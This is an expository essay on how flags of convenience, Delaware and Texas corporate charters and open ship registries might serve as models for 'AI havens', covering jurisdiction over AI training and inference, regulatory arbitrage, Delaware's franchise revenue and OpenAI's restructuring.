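# Flags of convenience, tax havens and data havens as models for AI havens

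## What a haven sells, and what an AI haven would be

A haven is a jurisdiction that earns money by offering outsiders laxer rules, lower taxes or more secrecy than they get at home. It can be a country, such as Liberia, or part of one, such as the US state of Delaware. The business began more than a century ago with company charters, then spread to ships' flags and later to bank accounts and investment funds. A few places have since tried to become havens for computer data, but they failed. Now that governments have begun to regulate artificial intelligence, some observers expect AI developers to move to AI havens, which would be small jurisdictions that leave them alone.

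The older havens work because a thing's legal seat, the place where its owner registers it, can be far from its real activity, meaning the ships, staff, machines, buildings and sales that produce the value. Thousands of hedge funds, trusts, banks and insurance companies have their legal seat in the Cayman Islands, Bermuda, the British Virgin Islands and similar places (Moon, 2017, *Corporate Domicile and the Myth of Offshore Territorial Sovereignty*). This separation is normal in shipping, where more than 70 per cent of the world's merchant fleet is on registers that accept foreign-owned ships, according to *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025).

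### Three ways for law to reach a business

A country's law can apply to a business because the business is registered there, does its work there, or has customers there. Usually all three are the same country, so the distinction is easy to miss. A bakery in Lyon, for example, is registered in France, bakes there and sells to people there.

Suppose a Greek shipping family owns a tanker, registers it in Liberia and sends it to Rotterdam with a cargo of crude oil. For most of the voyage, Liberia is the only country with authority over the ship. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships and, with a few exceptions, gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction on the high seas. Article 94 also requires the flag state to control its ships in "administrative, technical and social matters". Liberia must therefore police safety equipment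 and crew conditions on a ship that may never have visited a Liberian port. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho explains that international law gives the countries whose coasts the tanker passes few means of enforcement until it enters their internal waters.

Once the tanker docks in Rotterdam, Dutch inspectors can board it, check it against the international safety conventions and detain it if it fails. Choosing a flag whose government never signed a particular convention doesn't help the owner, because European port rules forbid inspectors to treat such a ship better than any other and require them to inspect it more closely. Some owners avoid these inspections; tankers that carry sanctioned oil, for example, typically stay out of foreign internal waters. Greek law, meanwhile, governs the office from which the family runs the ship.

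A Delaware company might own an AI model, train it in Texas and sell access to it to a customer in Paris. "Where the work happens" is ambiguous here, because AI involves two kinds of work, training and inference. Training builds the model. The developer feeds huge amounts of text, images or other data through a program and adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time someone asks it a question.

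Training and inference both need compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that the initial stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some developers use their own chips and others rent them. Inference takes far less compute per answer, but it continues for as long as the model has users, and models that reason at length before answering need more compute. Training produces a file of weights, which the developer can copy to another country and run there, so a model's training and inference may fall under different governments.

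Delaware has the least control over this model. Its law governs relations between the company's shareholders and managers, but covers almost nothing that the model does. Texan and US federal law govern the data centre, including its land, power supply and workers. The EU's AI Act applies in Paris because it can bind any provider whose system has an impact on the EU market, wherever the provider is (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold 2025, *AI regulation*). If the company answers its French customers' questions from a building in Norway, Norwegian law also governs that building.

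Registering a company abroad would protect an AI developer much less than a flag protects a shipowner. A tanker spends much of its working life where no country has territory, so no other state rivals the flag state's authority there. But a data centre stands on some country's land, and that country can send inspectors, cut the power or seize the machines, wherever the owner has registered.

Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, draws the opposite lesson from ships. He argues that shipowners skirt regulation even though ships are massive and easy to track, so virtual assets such as AI systems should be harder still to constrain. But the obstacle with ships is legal authority, since between ports only Liberia can act against a tanker flying its flag, even if every country knows where the tanker is. Nussbaum's argument applies better to a file of model weights than to a data centre. Lancieri and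 colleagues distinguish companies that depend on large, indivisible physical assets, which are exposed to the police powers of the state where they stand, from companies that supply something intangible and easy to copy, which can do so from a distance. AI has both features, so it is hard to say in general how well the analogy holds.

### What is on sale

Liberia can sell the Greek family its flag, but it has no power to grant an exemption from Dutch inspection. Any jurisdiction that sells registrations faces the same limit. It controls the law that depends on the legal seat, while the countries with the workers, machines and customers control the rest.

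The product is cheap to make, needing little more than a statute, a register and an office, but only a government can make it. *Why Is Elvis on Burkina Faso Postage Stamps?* (Slemrod, 2008) illustrates this with stamps. Collectors want stamps issued by countries, so Burkina Faso can earn money from a stamp with Elvis Presley on it, but nobody would buy one issued by a private printer. Slemrod treats this as one case of the commercialization of state sovereignty.

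*Tax Havens and the Commercialization of State Sovereignty* (2002) argues that the conditions for the trade arose from jurists' and policymakers' efforts to reconcile separate national legal systems with a rapidly integrating world market, rather than from a reaction to high taxes and heavy regulation after the Second World War. A firm that trades in twenty countries must have its legal existence somewhere, and if its owners may choose where, they can shop around.

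Moon argues that companies have used an offshore legal residence to limit the enforcement of US federal regulatory statutes, so a registration can sometimes weaken law that ought to apply on other grounds. A company's tie to its home country can also work against it. A US appeals court held that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails that it stored in European data centres. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act. According to Lancieri and colleagues, the act obliges US-based companies to hand over data under a warrant or subpoena wherever the server is. A company in Microsoft's position can therefore no longer avoid these demands by moving its servers abroad, and would have to stop being a US-based company.

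### Regulatory arbitrage and the dispute over where it leads

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging one's affairs so that a more lenient jurisdiction's rules apply. Legal scholars define it more broadly. Victor Fleischer's *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010) describes it as exploiting a gap between a deal's economics and its regulatory treatment, and Partnoy's *The Law of Two Prices* (2019) similarly places it between a transaction's economic substance and its legal classification. A tanker that switches from a Greek to a Liberian flag is a nearly pure case, because the law on board changes while the ship, the route and perhaps the crew stay the same.

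The term also covers moving the activity itself. Ringe (2016), in *Regulatory Competition in Global Financial Markets*, includes banks that shift their trading or other operations abroad. Lancieri and colleagues concentrate on companies that move an activity to a country with lighter rules and still hope to supply customers in the country they left. Their best example is Google Books. Google made sure that the books were scanned in the United States, where the fair-use defence protected the scanning, and then showed short extracts to readers in Europe. The scanning was the step that could have infringed European copyright if it had happened in Europe. This kind of arbitrage costs more than a new registration. Changing a ship's flag is mostly paperwork, but Google Books needed scanners running in the United States, and an AI developer moving a training run needs a data centre in the new location.

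Most firms usually do neither. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019) asks why companies do not use such a profitable technique more often, and starts from Fleischer's list of constraints: the law itself, transaction costs, professional norms, ethics and politics. Lancieri and colleagues also find that relocation is fairly rare, even among firms that deliver digital goods. They attribute this partly to companies knowing that a large government can respond by extending its rules to conduct abroad.

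People have long disagreed about how arbitrage affects the rules themselves. Pessimists describe a race to the bottom, in which one country loosens its standards to attract mobile firms, its neighbours lose business and tax revenue and loosen theirs in response, and everyone ends up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which courted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation inside the EU. Ireland gained well-paid jobs and exports while other member states bore some of the costs, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives.

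The optimists start from the economist Charles Tiebout's 1956 argument that people choose among towns much as they choose among shops, which pushes local governments to offer what people want. On this view, competition improves law, or at least fits it to different tastes. Competition has sometimes raised standards, too. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, cites work by Beth Simmons on countries with lenient rules for bank capital and company accounts. These countries had reason to adopt stricter foreign rules because strictness attracts foreign investors. *The Race to the Middle* (2025) argues that US states drift towards the middle. Corporations want rules they already know, compatible rules become more useful as more states adopt them, and a state with mainstream law is less likely to provoke Congress to intervene.

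Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed the research on labour rules, environmental protection, corporate governance, and banking and finance. They point out that a race to the top or the bottom requires firms to move in response to differences in regulation, and governments to write their rules to influence those moves. They found that both conditions rarely hold together. Much more often, domestic politics kept rules different from place to place, and where rules did converge, it was usually because governments deliberately harmonised them or copied one another. These findings count against the view that open borders naturally lead to a race to the bottom.

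It does leave the rare circumstances to explain, and havens are plausibly among them. Bradford helps identify these circumstances by distinguishing targets of regulation that can move from those that cannot. Consumers mostly stay where they are, so a firm that dislikes European product rules must comply or give up its European customers, and firms rarely give them up. Her contrasting examples are where a corporation incorporates and which flag a shipping company flies, the same choices that havens compete for. Downward pressure is therefore most likely on rules that depend on the legal seat, and least likely on rules that depend on where the customer lives. Rules about the workplace fall in between, and how exposed they are depends on what it costs to move the work.

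### Three things people mean by "AI haven"

People use the phrase for at least three arrangements, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

An AI haven can be a legal seat, a place where a developer incorporates while its engineers, chips and customers remain elsewhere. This arrangement closely resembles the Liberian flag and the Cayman fund. If the owners of the model in the example reincorporated from Delaware to Bermuda, they might change their company law, their tax bill and how much outsiders could learn about them. Texas law would still apply to the data centre, and the AI Act would still apply to sales in Paris.

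An AI haven can also be a host, a country that houses data centres under lighter rules or lower taxes. Most warnings about AI moving abroad seem to be about hosts. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises the argument, quotes OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight. United Nations University expects that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome might move development to a place with fewer restrictions. Tax could have the same effect. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions that unless jurisdictions coordinate, a levy on data centres may simply lead mobile firms to change where they train and run their models. A host can offer more than a registrar because it actually makes the rules for work done on its territory, but it also has to supply far more. Liberia could register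 ships without building them, whereas a host needs land, electricity and a great many chips within its borders.

In the remaining sense, an AI haven is an export base from which a company sells AI services to people in countries that restrict or forbid them. Online gambling companies have long worked this way, taking bets from people in places where the business is illegal, and Lancieri and colleagues note that blocking their sites is possible but difficult. The customer's country is entitled to apply its law to such sales, but the seller counts on it being unable to enforce that law.

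A single scheme can combine all of these. Nussbaum imagines a firm that wants to use a text-generating model with no safeguards to sway an election in a neighbouring country, and to sell the output to one of the parties. Its home country forbids this, so a holding company in Bermuda licenses the algorithm from an Irish firm, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. Nussbaum models the scheme on money laundering, and the comparison is convincing about how hard such a chain would be to investigate. But Bermuda has limited power over the scheme. Brazil could switch off the machines, and the buyer is a political party within reach of the courts in the country holding the election. The Bermudan company mainly makes it harder to find out who is behind the scheme.

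## Company charters in New Jersey and Delaware from the 1880s

In the United States, states rather than the federal government charter most companies, and founders can choose a state other than the one where they will do business. In the early 1880s this choice made little difference, because most states' laws had similar restrictions. A company generally could not own shares in another company, so large businesses that wanted to combine used a trust, in which the shareholders of many companies handed their shares to one board of trustees. Standard Oil formed one in 1882, and state prosecutors soon challenged such trusts in court.

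From 1888, New Jersey's legislature rewrote its company law to suit these businesses. The law soon allowed a New Jersey company to hold shares in any other, so a single holding company could legally replace a trust. *New Jersey Corporate Chartermongering, 1875–1929* (Grandy, 1989) describes an exchange in which the state liberalised its law and received incorporation fees and franchise taxes, which are charges for having a charter. Standard Oil made its New Jersey company the parent of the whole group in 1899. United States Steel took a New Jersey charter in 1901, although its main mills were around Pittsburgh and Chicago.

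Delaware copied the New Jersey law in 1899. Tabler's *How Delaware became a corporate tax haven* quotes the lawyer Samuel Arsht's account that the statute's drafters planned to start their own business incorporating companies under it. Delaware remained well behind New Jersey for more than a decade. In 1913 New Jersey's governor, Woodrow Wilson, won passage of seven antitrust statutes, the "Seven Sisters", which restricted holding companies, among other things. The standard account, which *Jurisdictional Competition and Corporate Law* (2025) repeats, is that these acts set off an exodus to Delaware. According to California Corporate & Securities Law's *SB 75 May Prove To Be Delaware's Seven Sisters* (2015), New Jersey repealed them less than five years later, too late to repair the damage.

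Grandy points to a slower cause, a change in New Jersey's economy. The two explanations are compatible, since a state with other sources of income has less to lose by annoying the companies on its register. Not all companies left New Jersey. ExxonMobil, the successor to Standard Oil of New Jersey, kept its charter there until July 2026.

Even at the height of the trade, a charter from a friendly state didn't protect a company everywhere. Lamoreaux's *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations* questions the usual story that by the early twentieth century the states had largely left the federal government to deal with the trusts. It cites Herbert Casson, a writer of the period who thought the south-western states were winning their fight against the trusts. Texas, for example, prosecuted the Waters-Pierce Oil Company, a Standard Oil affiliate with a Missouri charter. Texas courts fined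 the company more than $1.6 million and expelled it from the state, and the US Supreme Court upheld the penalty in 1909.

### The internal affairs doctrine

In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled a $56 billion pay package that Tesla had granted its chief executive, Elon Musk. Tesla had its head office in Texas and factories in several states and countries, but Delaware law applied because the company had a Delaware charter. Under the US internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation governs relations between a company's owners and managers.

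Under the internal affairs doctrine, a court applies the law of the state that issued a company's charter to disputes over how the company is governed, even if the court sits elsewhere. Such disputes include shareholders' complaints that the directors overpaid an executive, withheld a vote or sold the company too cheaply. When the claim comes from an injured worker, a cheated customer or a neighbour with a polluted well, the charter is nearly irrelevant, and the court looks to the place where the work, the sale or the harm occurred. A Texas court would therefore use Delaware law to decide whether a Delaware company's directors had breached their duties to shareholders, and Texas law to decide whether the company's Houston warehouse was safe.

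The practical reason for the rule is that a company with shareholders in fifty states can't elect its board under fifty sets of rules. Labour, safety, consumer and environmental laws don't create this problem, so the federal government and the states where the company operates still set them.

The doctrine depends on cooperation from other states, which is incomplete. California claims the right to apply some of its own shareholder-rights rules to certain unlisted companies chartered in other states, if most of their business and most of their shareholders are in California. Delaware's Supreme Court rejected that claim in 2005, so which state's rules apply may depend on which state's court hears the case first.

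Delaware charges companies a franchise tax for holding a Delaware charter. Texas also has a franchise tax, but bases it on business done in Texas. A company operating there therefore can't avoid the Texas tax by changing its legal seat, as Benjamin Edwards and Carliss Chatman observe in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Edwards & Chatman on DExit for Dollars* (2026).

### The dispute over Delaware

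The academic argument about Delaware is mostly about shareholders, because a charter governs so little else. William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share markets, began the modern debate in 1974 with *Federalism and Corporate Law*. He argued that managers effectively choose where a company is chartered, so a state that wants the fees will write law that pleases managers at the shareholders' expense. He cited Delaware's statutes and judgments, which he thought had steadily lowered the standards for directors. He called this a "race for the bottom" and wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

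Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that Cary had overlooked share prices. If Delaware let managers plunder their companies, investors would pay less for Delaware shares. Raising money would then cost the companies more, and eventually somebody would buy them cheaply and dismiss the managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs should therefore incorporate under laws that investors like. The argument is weakest for takeover law, because a manager may gain a great deal from a law that blocks hostile bids, even if it lowers the share price. Lucian Bebchuk made this objection in 1992.

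Roberta Romano argued in 1985 that companies trust Delaware not to change its law after they incorporate there because the state depends on their fees. Newsday's *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026) quotes her argument that this dependence "precommits the state to not welching on its corporate customers". Losing the same income would barely affect a large state, so its promise would be less credible. Romano's argument explains why Delaware's law is dependable, but not whether it is dependable for shareholders or for managers.

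In 2001, Robert Daines tested whether incorporating in Delaware raised a firm's value. He compared listed US firms between 1981 and 1996 using Tobin's Q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. Delaware firms had a higher Q than similar firms incorporated elsewhere and were more likely to receive takeover bids. This supports Winter's argument, although Delaware may instead have attracted better firms. In 2004, Guhan Subramanian found that only smaller firms had the advantage and that it had disappeared after 1996.

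More recent evidence comes from share prices on the day a company announces that it wants to move. The SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026) reports an average change of −0.22 per cent across 47 firms, with a standard deviation of 2.86 per cent. The standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, so the average is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The sample is too small to exclude a modest effect, but a large and uniform one looks unlikely.

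Both Cary and Winter assumed that states compete. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar disputed this in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (2002). They found that no state except Delaware was making a serious effort to attract listed companies. Most states earned little or no tax from an additional charter. A challenger would also have needed specialised courts and years of precedent, and the revenue would barely have mattered in a large state's budget. Most companies that did not choose Delaware kept their charter in the state where they had their head office. This evidence suggests that Delaware was closer to a monopolist than to a leading competitor.

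### What Delaware earns

Delaware's corporate franchise tax raised $1,329 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, equal to about 19 per cent of the state's net general revenue of $7,017 million, according to the Delaware Department of Finance's *Monthly Financial Report* (2026). A similar tax on limited partnerships and limited liability companies, which are more flexible forms of business than a corporation, raised another $557 million. After refunds, the two taxes supplied 26.6 per cent of net general revenue.

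Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* puts franchise taxes alone at about a third of Delaware's revenue, which is too high. Adding filing fees and abandoned property, such as uncashed cheques, does bring the total to about a third. Much of this property goes to Delaware because the company that owes the money has a Delaware charter.

Delaware had 2.29 million entities on its register at the end of 2025, more than two for every resident. The Delaware Department of State's *DOS Incorporation Report* (2026) counts only 425,765 of these as corporations. Listed companies are a tiny fraction of those corporations, but they matter disproportionately because the largest pay up to $250,000 a year each and their disputes produce precedents that other companies rely on.

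### Departures to Texas and Nevada

Musk responded to the pay ruling by moving the legal seats of SpaceX and Tesla to Texas in 2024. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the pay package in December 2025, but by then other companies had also left Delaware. Mayer Brown's *Reincorporation Considerations* (2026) describes how the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz moved its main business to Nevada, complaining of a lack of judicial certainty in Delaware, and urged others to consider leaving. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase gave much the same reason for moving to Texas.

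Nevada and Texas also offer managers more protection. Nevada generally makes directors pay damages only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. Texas changed its code in 2025 to let a listed company set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3 per cent of its shares, for shareholders who want to sue on its behalf. It also wrote the business judgment rule into statute, under which courts presume that directors acted in good faith and with care.

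Jetley and Mulford's *DExit Trends* counted 33 listed companies worth at least $250 million that left Delaware between January 2024 and 1 July 2026, while five moved in. There were 3,579 listed companies of that size with headquarters in the United States. Twelve of the 33 left in the first half of 2026, seven for Texas and five for Nevada. The largest of the twelve was the computer maker Dell, worth $258 billion. *Choosing Your Corporate Home*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, includes smaller companies and gives more than 50 departures in two years. LexBlog's *July Reincorporation Update* (2026) added four Texas energy businesses with $89 billion in equity, none of them a corporation.

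Delaware's position among new companies is less settled. Edwards and Chatman put its share of stock market flotations in 2025 at 61.8 per cent, while Jetley and Mulford put it at 77 per cent in their sample of larger firms. Jetley and Mulford's figure recovered to 87 per cent in the first half of 2026, but Delaware's share by market value was only 7 per cent because SpaceX, worth $1.77 trillion, floated with a Texas charter.

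Most of the companies that leave have a founder or another large shareholder in control. Michael Dell, for example, held 78 per cent of the votes at Dell. A move is harder to get approved where ownership is dispersed, because large institutional investors and the firms that advise them on voting have often opposed it. In June 2026, shareholders of Archer Aviation, an aircraft developer, defeated a proposed move to Texas, with just under 31 per cent support. This pattern fits Cary's argument better than Winter's, because the people most eager to move are insiders whom shareholders might sue, and they can move most easily when they control the vote.

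Delaware responded with SB 21, a statute its governor signed in March 2025. It changed the rules for deals in which a controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest. Previously, a company that wanted the courts to defer to such a deal needed approval from both independent directors and the other shareholders. Now either approval is enough for most deals, though not for one that takes the company private. A shareholder with less than a third of the votes also no longer counts as controlling. The judge in the Tesla case had treated Musk as a controlling shareholder for the purposes of his pay, although he held only about 22 per cent. SB 21 also limits shareholders' demands to see company records, as Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!* (2026) explains.

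A shareholder of Clearway Energy challenged SB 21, and on 27 February 2026 Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21*, the court held that the law did not unconstitutionally strip the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialised business court, of its powers. It also held that the legislature could apply the new rules to claims that had arisen before the law passed. Potter Anderson, the law firm that represented the state, reports that SB 21's supporters had stressed the need to protect franchise revenue.

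SB 21 is therefore good evidence that Delaware's dependence on fees affects its law. As Romano predicted, the state looked after its customers. But the customers it feared losing were controlling shareholders, and it kept them partly by reducing what other shareholders could sue over, which is close to what Cary had warned about.

So far the departures have cost Delaware little. If all 33 companies in Jetley and Mulford's count had paid the maximum of $250,000, the state would have lost about $8 million a year, or 0.6 per cent of its franchise tax revenue. In June 2026 the Delaware Department of Finance (2026) forecast that this revenue would stay at $1,344 million in each of the next two fiscal years. Edwards and Chatman think the tax may drive some companies out, because it recurs every year. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, a perpetual charge of $200,000 a year has a present value of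 $2.5 million. That sum is negligible for Dell, but it is nearly 1 per cent of the value of a company worth $300 million.

Kahan and Kamar's conclusion now needs a qualification, since Texas is plainly trying to win charters. It has little money at stake, though. Bloomberg columnist Justin Fox notes that Texas does not report the income from these companies separately, and argues that it has therefore not made the kind of pledge Romano describes. In November 2026, Texas voters replaced all three judges on an appeals court created partly for business cases, and elected a Democratic governor, who will choose the state's business court judges in 2028. Fox expects this to strengthen Delaware. Even if he is wrong, companies that went to Texas for friendlier courts cannot count on the state's need for charter revenue to keep those courts friendly.

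### What a charter does for an AI developer

The leading US developers all have their legal seat in an American state, and most of them chose Delaware.

| Developer | Legal seat | Head office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware | San Francisco, California |
| Anthropic | Delaware | San Francisco, California |
| Google (through its parent, Alphabet) | Delaware | Mountain View, California |
| Meta | Delaware | Menlo Park, California |
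| Amazon | Delaware | Seattle, Washington |
| Microsoft | Washington | Redmond, Washington |
| xAI (through its parent, SpaceX) | Texas | Starbase, Texas |

Inference Magazine mentions reports that Meta was considering a move to Texas, but Jetley and Mulford's list of large companies that had moved by July 2026 does not include Meta.

At these companies, as at a carmaker, the charter and the law behind it determine who appoints the directors, what the directors must aim at and who can sue them. These rules matter more at OpenAI and Anthropic, which say they exist to make AI benefit humanity. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose written in the charter. Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue to enforce that balance, so a member of the public can't sue under it for a betrayal of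 Anthropic's purpose. Anthropic's charter also lets a separate trust elect a majority of the board.

OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 shows that the state where an organisation is chartered can share authority over it with the state where it is based. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit, and from 2019 it raised money through a profit-making subsidiary that the non-profit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business without the non-profit's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had a say because she supervises charities with Delaware charters. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had a say because OpenAI's headquarters and charitable assets were in California, whose charity law protects such assets whichever state issued the charter.

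After talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control. In October the attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead on conditions. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company and the power to appoint and remove its directors. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can stop a model's release. Bonta also obtained OpenAI's commitment to stay in California.

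Delaware thus had to share authority even over who controls the company, a core internal matter. It has much less authority over how the company's models affect other people. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court over his conversations with ChatGPT. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement under federal law, and state AI safety laws can likewise bind a developer with an out-of-state charter. The non-profit would have struggled to move its assets to a haven such as the Cayman Islands, since both attorneys general could have gone to court to stop it.

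## Ship registries from 1919

Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had used a New Jersey charter to hold its American companies together, was one of the first large firms to look abroad for a convenient flag for its ships. After the First World War, the Allies wanted its German subsidiary's tankers as reparations. The company transferred four of them to a new firm in Danzig, a mostly German port that the Treaty of Versailles had made a self-governing Free City. The Reparations Commission decided that Danzig's ships did not count as Germany's. The historian Rodney Carlisle, in *Danzig*, suggests that the company's law firm, Sullivan and Cromwell, applied to ships what it had learned from finding convenient American states for company charters. The Danzig fleet grew to about 32 tankers. In 1935 the company moved the remaining 25 to Panama, which had opened its register to foreign owners in 1919.

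### Why a ship needs a nationality

A ship has the nationality of the country where its owner registers it, and on the high seas that country's rules apply on board. If a ship has no nationality, any country's warship may board it to check its status, and no government will protest on the ship's behalf. It will also struggle to do business, because ports ask for certificates that a flag state has to issue, and banks lend against a ship only if a register records their mortgage.

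The flag state decides who may own the ship, which nationalities may crew it and what the owner pays. It certifies that the ship meets the international conventions on safety and pollution, although most flag states leave the surveys to classification societies, private firms that inspect ships for a fee. It also investigates accidents, and its criminal law applies on board.

A ship's flag changes much more than a company's charter does. In 1963 the US Supreme Court considered ships that had foreign crews and flew the Honduran flag but ultimately belonged to an American company, United Fruit. It held that US labour-relations law did not cover the crews, because the law of the flag ordinarily governs a ship's internal affairs. The internal affairs doctrine for companies has a similar name, but a ship's internal affairs also include its workforce.

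The 1958 Convention on the High Seas and the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea both require a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but neither defines the term. Critics of open registries took it to mean that the ship's owner or crew should come from the flag state. A UN conference wrote a version of that rule into a treaty in 1986, but too few states ratified the treaty for it to take effect.

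The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave "genuine link" a weaker meaning in 1999. Guinea had arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker flying the flag of St Vincent and the Grenadines, and argued that it need not recognise the ship's nationality because there was no genuine link. The tribunal held that the requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, and that other states can't use it to challenge the validity of a registration. A government that thinks a flag state is neglecting a ship may report the facts to that state, which must look into them.

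In practice, the link between a ship and its flag state is the registration itself and the state's duty to supervise the ship, and the state largely polices its own compliance with that duty. Many registers also require a local owner, but an offshore company formed for the purpose meets this requirement.

### Panama, Liberia and their imitators

Panama let shipowners hire crews from anywhere, charged fees based on tonnage and took little or no tax on their income. In 1922 American owners moved two liners to the Panamanian flag so that the ships could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Before the United States entered the Second World War, its neutrality law kept American ships out of the war zones, but officials let owners transfer ships to Panama so that the ships could supply Britain.

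The United States could tolerate this because it had great influence over Panama. It had backed the country's secession from Colombia in 1903 and obtained a treaty right to intervene there. Carlisle's *Second Registers* (2009) says the Panamanian and Liberian registers began, in effect, as second registers for the United States. The owners got cheaper crews, and American defence planners expected to be able to requisition the ships in a war, although some officials doubted that the ships would be available.

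By the end of the Second World War, Panamanian officials were demanding such large private payments that shipowners wanted an alternative, according to Carlisle's *The “American Century” Implemented* (1980). Liberia had close American ties, since an American charity had founded it as a settlement for freed slaves. Edward Stettinius, who had been US Secretary of State in 1944 and 1945, had formed a company to develop Liberia's economy. The company set up the Liberian register in 1948, and Standard Oil's staff reviewed the draft maritime law.

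Liberia's register is still under private American management. Chambers' *Shipping 2026* (2026) notes that the Liberian International Ship and Corporate Registry (LISCR), which runs the register for the government, is a Delaware limited liability company. Because most of the work took place in the United States, the register kept operating through Liberia's civil wars between 1989 and 2003. Shipowners used Liberia's legal status as a state and needed very little from its institutions.

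Other countries could copy this easily. Cyprus opened its register in 1964, Singapore in 1966, Malta in 1973, the Bahamas in 1976 and Vanuatu in 1981. Carlisle explains that newly independent states were looking for revenue, and that many also offered foreigners company registration and banking. At least 14 more open registries followed from the mid-1980s. Bolivia and Mongolia, which have no seaports, were among the countries that opened one.

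### What one ship pays and saves

A bulk carrier of 40,000 gross tons, a measure of the ship's internal volume, can carry roughly 75,000 tonnes of coal or grain. Under Panama's long-standing tariff, registering a ship of this size costs $3,000 plus 10 cents for each gross ton above 15,000, or $5,500 in total. Every year after that, the owner pays a consular fee of $3,000 and 10 cents per net ton, which measures the space for cargo. If the ship measures 25,000 net tons, the annual bill is also $5,500, before inspection charges.

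An American owner can save a great deal on wages by registering a ship abroad. The US Maritime Administration compared costs in 2010 and found that crewing a US-flag ship cost about $13,700 a day, and a foreign-flag ship about $2,600. The difference is about $4 million a year, more than 700 times Panama's annual charge. Owners from countries with cheaper seafarers, or with laxer rules on whom they may hire, save less.

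The tax saving also depends on the owner's home country. If the ship made a profit of $3 million, US federal corporate tax at 21 per cent would be $630,000, while Panama would not tax the profit. But the United States may still tax an American owner's foreign subsidiary. A Greek owner would gain little, since Greece already taxes its ships by tonnage instead of profit.

Crew rules matter far more to shipowners than small differences in registration fees. In the mid-1990s the Isle of Man charged a one-time fee of £375 plus the cost of a survey, and no annual tonnage tax. Carlisle cites a consultant's calculation that it was the cheapest register for large tankers, yet Panama and Liberia had far more tonnage. Carlisle's explanation is that the Isle of Man insisted on well-maintained ships and many owners would pay more for a less demanding flag. That is plausible for the period, although lenders'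 familiarity with Panamanian and Liberian mortgages may also have helped.

### The size of the trade and Liberia's share of the money

At the start of 2026 the world's ships could carry 2.5 billion deadweight tons, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had about 45 per cent of this capacity on their registers, while the largest owners were in Greece, China and Japan.

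| Register | Carrying capacity, 1 January 2026 (million deadweight tons) | Size, 1 September 2026 (million gross tons) | Change in gross tons during 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 447 | 317.4 | +8.7% |
| Panama | 350 | 196.0 | −15% |
| Marshall Islands | 318 | 212.7 | +8.7% |

Panama had the world's largest register for three decades until Liberia passed it in 2023. Its register lost tonnage in 2026, according to September figures from the shipping data firm Clarksons reported in allAfrica's *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry* (2026), and the loss shows how exposed the business is. After Panama removed operators linked to the Hong Kong company CK Hutchison from two ports on its canal, Chinese authorities scrutinized Panamanian ships more closely, and some Chinese leasing companies would finance new ships only if owners left the Panamanian flag. Panama had also stopped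 accepting tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old, which may explain some of the fall.

China can also make a flag more attractive. The Liberian Registry advertises a 28 per cent saving on Chinese port dues under a maritime agreement between Liberia and China. The two countries have renewed the agreement until December 2029, according to Infomarine's *Updated Marine Notice on Liberia-China maritime agreement*. Liberia is thus partly selling better treatment in Chinese ports, which China could withdraw.

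The Liberian treasury receives little from this tonnage. The Liberia Revenue Authority's *Annual Report 2025* gives total revenue of $885.1 million and puts maritime revenue 30 per cent below target. The authority had hoped for an extra $6 million from the agreement with China but did not receive all of it. The authority's *Fiscal Year 2025 First Quarter Revenue Performance Report* (2025) lists a maritime budget of $14 million for the year, apparently without the Chinese money. The full target was therefore probably about $20 million, and the authority probably collected about $14 million, or 1.6 per cent of total revenue. This estimate fits the unaudited *Financial Statements of the Consolidated Fund Account* from Liberia's Ministry of Finance and Development Planning, which record $14 million in 2024 and $9.75 million in 2023.

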